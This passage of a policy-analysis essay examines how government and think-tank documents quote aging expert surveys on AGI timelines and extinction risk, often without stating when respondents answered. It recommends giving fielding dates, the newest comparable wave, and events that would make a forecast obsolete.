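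The other three are unofficial but bear on policy. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which Todd wrote in March 2025 for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, reviews forecasts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, warns that people could lose control of advanced AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a separate survey of AI experts and discusses earlier ones.

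| Document | Published | Respondents answered | Figure quoted | Age of newest answers | Does the reader learn the age? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Government | October 2023, updated April 2025 | 2011–2022, including two ESPAI waves | 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040–2068 | 14 months | Yes, in the same sentence |
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | February 2025 | October 2023 | None; cited for the possibility of extinction | 16 months | Not where it cites the survey |
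| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | February 2025 | Autumn 2019 | Human-level AI by 2060 | 64 months | Not where it gives the figure |
| 80,000 Hours | March 2025 | October 2023 | 25% chance of HLMI by the early 2030s, 50% by 2047 | 17 months | Yes, with a warning |
| ITU | 2025 | October 2023 | The same | At least 20 months | Yes, but without a warning |
| RAND review | April 2026 | October 2023 | HLMI by 2047, FAOL by 2116 | 30 months | Only in a footnote and a later chapter |

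The list is unlikely to be complete. There is no confirmed example from the UK Parliament or the US Congress.

The UK Government paper is the most open about the age of its evidence. It also warns that the surveys use different questions and definitions, and that some have small samples, poor designs or selection bias. But its web page is now labelled "Updated 28 April 2025", although its latest surveys are from 2022. A reader who trusted the label would have missed the 2023 wave, which showed the largest shift in the series and whose results had been public for 15 months by that date.

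*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* uses the present tense to report that Zhang and colleagues' survey "finds a median of 2060", although the respondents answered three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the same paper, that release significantly affected how researchers saw progress toward human-level AI, yet the paper gives the 2060 date without a caution.

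### The RAND review

The RAND review shows how a correct citation can still mislead. Its summary cites the 2023 answers as 2025. It also calls the survey that collected them the "most recent" large one, which was probably true of surveys with a published HLMI date, and describes a 13-year shift from a survey "conducted just one year earlier". Someone who read only the summary could conclude that researchers changed their forecasts between 2024 and 2025, about two years later than they did.

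Checking citations more carefully would not have solved this. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the human team reports that it corrected wrong publication years and outdated information in the drafts. The year 2025 remained because it is the correct year for the journal article.

Two definitions are also wrong. The summary says that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey asks only about feasibility. A labor ministry could therefore mistake 2116 for the date by which machines will have replaced workers. A later chapter defines HLMI as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is the easier standard from Müller and Bostrom's survey. The summary defines HLMI correctly.

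The review is more careful about the general weaknesses of expert surveys. It notes that small changes in wording can change the answers, that respondents may be unusually optimistic about AI, and that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. It also describes a "moving horizon", the tendency of older predictions to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were made. The 2023 wave's forecast of HLMI in 24 years fits this pattern, but the forecasts of 45 and 38 years in the two waves before it do not.

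Even recent survey answers can become outdated soon after a policy document quotes them. To show how much experts disagree, the review cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 and another quarter gave it a 30% chance. AI solved one of these problems within seven months of the review's publication.

### Planning for the wrong year

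A date that is too late can delay preparation. Suppose a government department needs ten years to reform job training and wants to finish before HLMI arrives. If it takes 2047 as its deadline, it can wait until 2037. If researchers would now say 2037, which is well within the uncertainty of a three-year-old result, the department has to start in 2027.

Choosing the 50% date as the deadline may be a bigger mistake than using an old survey. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers in 2023 gave HLMI a 25% chance of arriving by the early 2030s. To be ready by then, a department would have had to start its ten-year reform before the survey took place.

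Outdated surveys pose a greater risk to policies that depend on a particular forecast. The RAND review argues that governments should invest in technical expertise and in testing AI systems whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, so an outdated date does little harm to those policies. But waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if there is plenty of time.

Old forecasts of narrower events can be even more misleading. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. An official who read this today might ignore the possibility for years, but the AI Futures Project's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably exist in 2027. They could be wrong, and they define the event differently, but the 2023 figure is no reason to dismiss their forecast.

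An old survey can also make groups seem to disagree more than they do. ITU compares the 2023 survey with statements from spring 2025 by two Google leaders, Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin. Hassabis thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and Brin suggested it would come before 2030. ITU concludes that surveys "paint a slower trajectory". Part of the gap could come from the year and a half between the answers, though researchers may well be more cautious than company leaders. 80,000 Hours warns in an article that researchers "would probably give earlier answers in 2025". The only footnote to ITU's sentence about the survey cites this article, but ITU omits the warning.

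### Yesterday's trend

A change between two waves shows how opinion moved in that period, but opinion can later move faster, stop or reverse. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, the median date for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to 2031 in December 2024, according to the RAND review and 80,000 Hours. By early 2026 the RAND review put it at about 2033, so anyone who assumed the fall had continued over that year would have been wrong about the direction, though the change was small.

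The review itself describes a trend that later reversed. According to a footnote, Daniel Kokotajlo had recently moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030, and the review calls this a healthy sign that forecasters respond to evidence. By November 2026 his team had moved its dates earlier again, and *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. An official reading the review that month would have found a seven-month-old account of forecasters becoming more cautious.

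This weakens one of the review's more useful judgements, that the shift toward earlier dates is a highly robust signal and any specific date is a weak one. That judgement is reasonable for the past five years as a whole. But a policymaker who quotes the 13-year shift is using two waves, and the newer one was already two and a half years old when the review appeared.

### One survey cited several times

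Documents that repeat the same survey can look like independent support for it. ITU writes that a "2025 meta-review of expert forecasts" echoed the survey's result, but that meta-review is the 80,000 Hours article, which took its figures for AI researchers from the same survey.

The RAND review has a milder version of the problem. It lists the ESPAI article, the 80,000 Hours article and Metaculus as evidence that forecasts have become earlier. The 80,000 Hours article draws on the other two, though it also includes company leaders and two groups of expert forecasters, so the list contains less independent evidence than three separate sources would.

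Suppose four surveys have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of six years. The error of their average has a standard deviation of three years. If four documents all quote the same survey, the error of the average of their figures still has a standard deviation of six years, and adding more documents that quote that survey doesn't reduce it.

### Old figures for the risk of extinction

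People on both sides of the debate about AI risk can use the 5% median for extinction or severe disempowerment. Headlines in January 2024 presented it as a warning, and Scientific American published a reply that called the risks exaggerated. As the figure ages, each side can also claim that time has strengthened its case, though neither claim is a substitute for a new survey. A worried writer might argue that researchers must be more alarmed now that AI is far more capable. A sceptic might answer that the median was the same in 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

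The UK Government paper includes a standard scale for putting probabilities into words, on which 0–5% is a "remote chance" and 10–20% is "highly unlikely". The medians in the 2023 wave were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so an official could justify either phrase with the same survey.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* largely avoids these problems by not quoting a number. It cites the survey to show that many AI researchers think a loss of control could lead to human extinction, and adds that opinions on the probability vary. This claim is less precise than a percentage, but it would still be true if researchers' estimates changed moderately.

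Policy documents can also cite a signed statement instead of a survey, but statements age too. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, notes in its passage on loss of control that several hundred researchers and developers had "recently" signed a call to make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They had signed it in 2023. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had pointed out that the statement does not explicitly mention loss of control, but the 2025 passage lists loss of control among the concerns that led people to sign. Such a statement shows who is worried, but not how likely they think the danger is or how many of their colleagues disagree.

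### Dates and attitudes

Forecast dates seem to age faster than attitudes, although attitudes also change. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, quotes the 2016 wave, in which 48% of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority and 12% wanted less. In 2022, 68% wanted more. Relying on the 2016 figure that year would have understated support by 20 percentage points, but it would still have been correct to conclude that supporters far outnumbered opponents.

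A broad conclusion of this kind can still hold after a large change in the number behind it, but a policy that depends on a specific forecast year needs revising when the forecast changes. Between 2022 and 2023, support for more safety research rose by only two points, while the forecast date for HLMI moved by thirteen years.

Policy writers still need to give the year when they cite researchers' support for safety research, because respondents compared the amount they wanted with the level at the time. They can safely say that in 2023 most researchers wanted more safety research than society was then doing.

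### What old waves are good for

An old wave is useful as a baseline. Without the 2022 wave, nobody could have known that the 2047 date was a sharp change. New surveys cannot recover what researchers thought in 2022, because people remember their past opinions imperfectly and may adjust those memories to fit later events.

Old waves also record opinions from before AI attracted so much publicity and money. The UK Government paper warns that many experts who expect AGI soon have a commercial interest in it, and considers it highly likely that such incentives influence what industry figures say in public and in private. The money at stake has grown since then, with capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubling between 2023 and 2025, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). If a new survey gave much earlier dates, the waves from 2016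 and 2022 would help readers judge how far opinion had moved since the boom began. Self-interest affected those waves too, since AI researchers already depended on funding and public interest, but the pressure was probably weaker.

An infrequent survey can also be better than a frequently updated forecast if readers know whom the survey represents. AI Impacts invites authors from a defined list of venues and reports how many reply. Metaculus forecasts change daily, but 80,000 Hours suspects that they come from people unusually interested in AI. The RAND review adds that forecasting platforms have to define AGI narrowly enough to settle the question, which probably produces earlier dates. The 2023 ESPAI wave is therefore better evidence of what published researchers believed, despite its age. Metaculus is more useful for seeing whether a new AI model has changed expectations.

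Wide ranges also hold up better than single dates. The UK Government paper gave a range of 2040–2068 in the same month that researchers were answering the 2023 survey, and their date of 2047 fell inside it. The range is too wide to give a planner much guidance, and it still leaves out the 2016 wave's FAOL date of 2136, but it conveys the uncertainty better than a single year would. Grace and colleagues treat researchers' predictions as one piece of evidence among others, not as a reliable guide to the truth. A document that does the same has less to correct when the predictions go out of date.

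### Whether a survey has changed a decision

There is no confirmed case of a government making a different decision because a document quoted one of these surveys, so the harm from outdated results is plausible but unproven. According to the RAND review, decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because they cannot learn from a probability alone how their own choices would change the outcome.

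The closest evidence comes from policy exercises in 2024, which the review also describes. Participants made very different recommendations depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. This suggests that a forecast date can affect policy if officials believe it. But people may choose more freely in an exercise than in a government that has to fund its choices and answer to voters.

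British planners can now use *AI Scenarios 2030* without relying on a survey's forecast date for HLMI. It describes five possible futures and deliberately assigns them no likelihoods. In the most extreme, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. A department can test its plans against that future whether researchers expect HLMI in 2047 or ten years earlier. The office reports that departments across government used its previous scenarios, which it developed in 2023 and published in 2025. It completely rewrote the evidence for the new ones.

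A department with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on preparing for each scenario. For that it needs some idea of how likely each one is, which the scenarios themselves don't provide. A recent survey could help, but an old one is weak evidence.

### What a policy document should state

The simplest improvement is to put the fielding date next to the number. "Researchers surveyed in October 2023" is only slightly longer than "a recent survey", and it stays accurate as the document ages. The publication year can go in the reference list. If a government later updates the document, it should say whether it has checked the survey figures.

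Writers should also give the newest comparable wave, one with the same question and a similar sample. A writer in December 2026, for example, should check whether the report on the 2024 wave includes an HLMI date before quoting 2047. If no newer result exists, the document should say so. Writers can also cite a more recent survey of different people beside the old one if they explain the differences, as Kestin and Soares did when they compared their audience with ESPAI respondents.

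Finally, a document can name an event that would make the figure obsolete. The event should be easy to observe and come well before the date in question. The RAND review suggests two signs that long timelines need revision: AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The first is easier to check. *AI Scenarios 2030* reports that the length of software tasks AI could complete about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, with early signs of AI completing tasks that last weeks. Checking the second depends largely on data that AI companies keep private, as the review acknowledges.

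Forecasts from the same survey can also be a warning sign. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. If AI reaches that level in 2027, readers would have reason to be more cautious about the panel's other forecasts from that wave.

Someone has to watch for these events and revise the document. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) states that "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision". The *International AI Safety Report* received two updates in late 2025 because AI was advancing too quickly for a yearly report to keep up.

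A policy paper from early 2024 could have followed all of this advice in three sentences:

> In October 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In summer 2022, the answer to the same question was 2060. It would be worth looking for a newer figure if AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, which respondents in 2023 did not expect until 2050.

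AI solved such a problem in autumn 2026, so anyone who still used the paper would have known that its forecast needed replacing.
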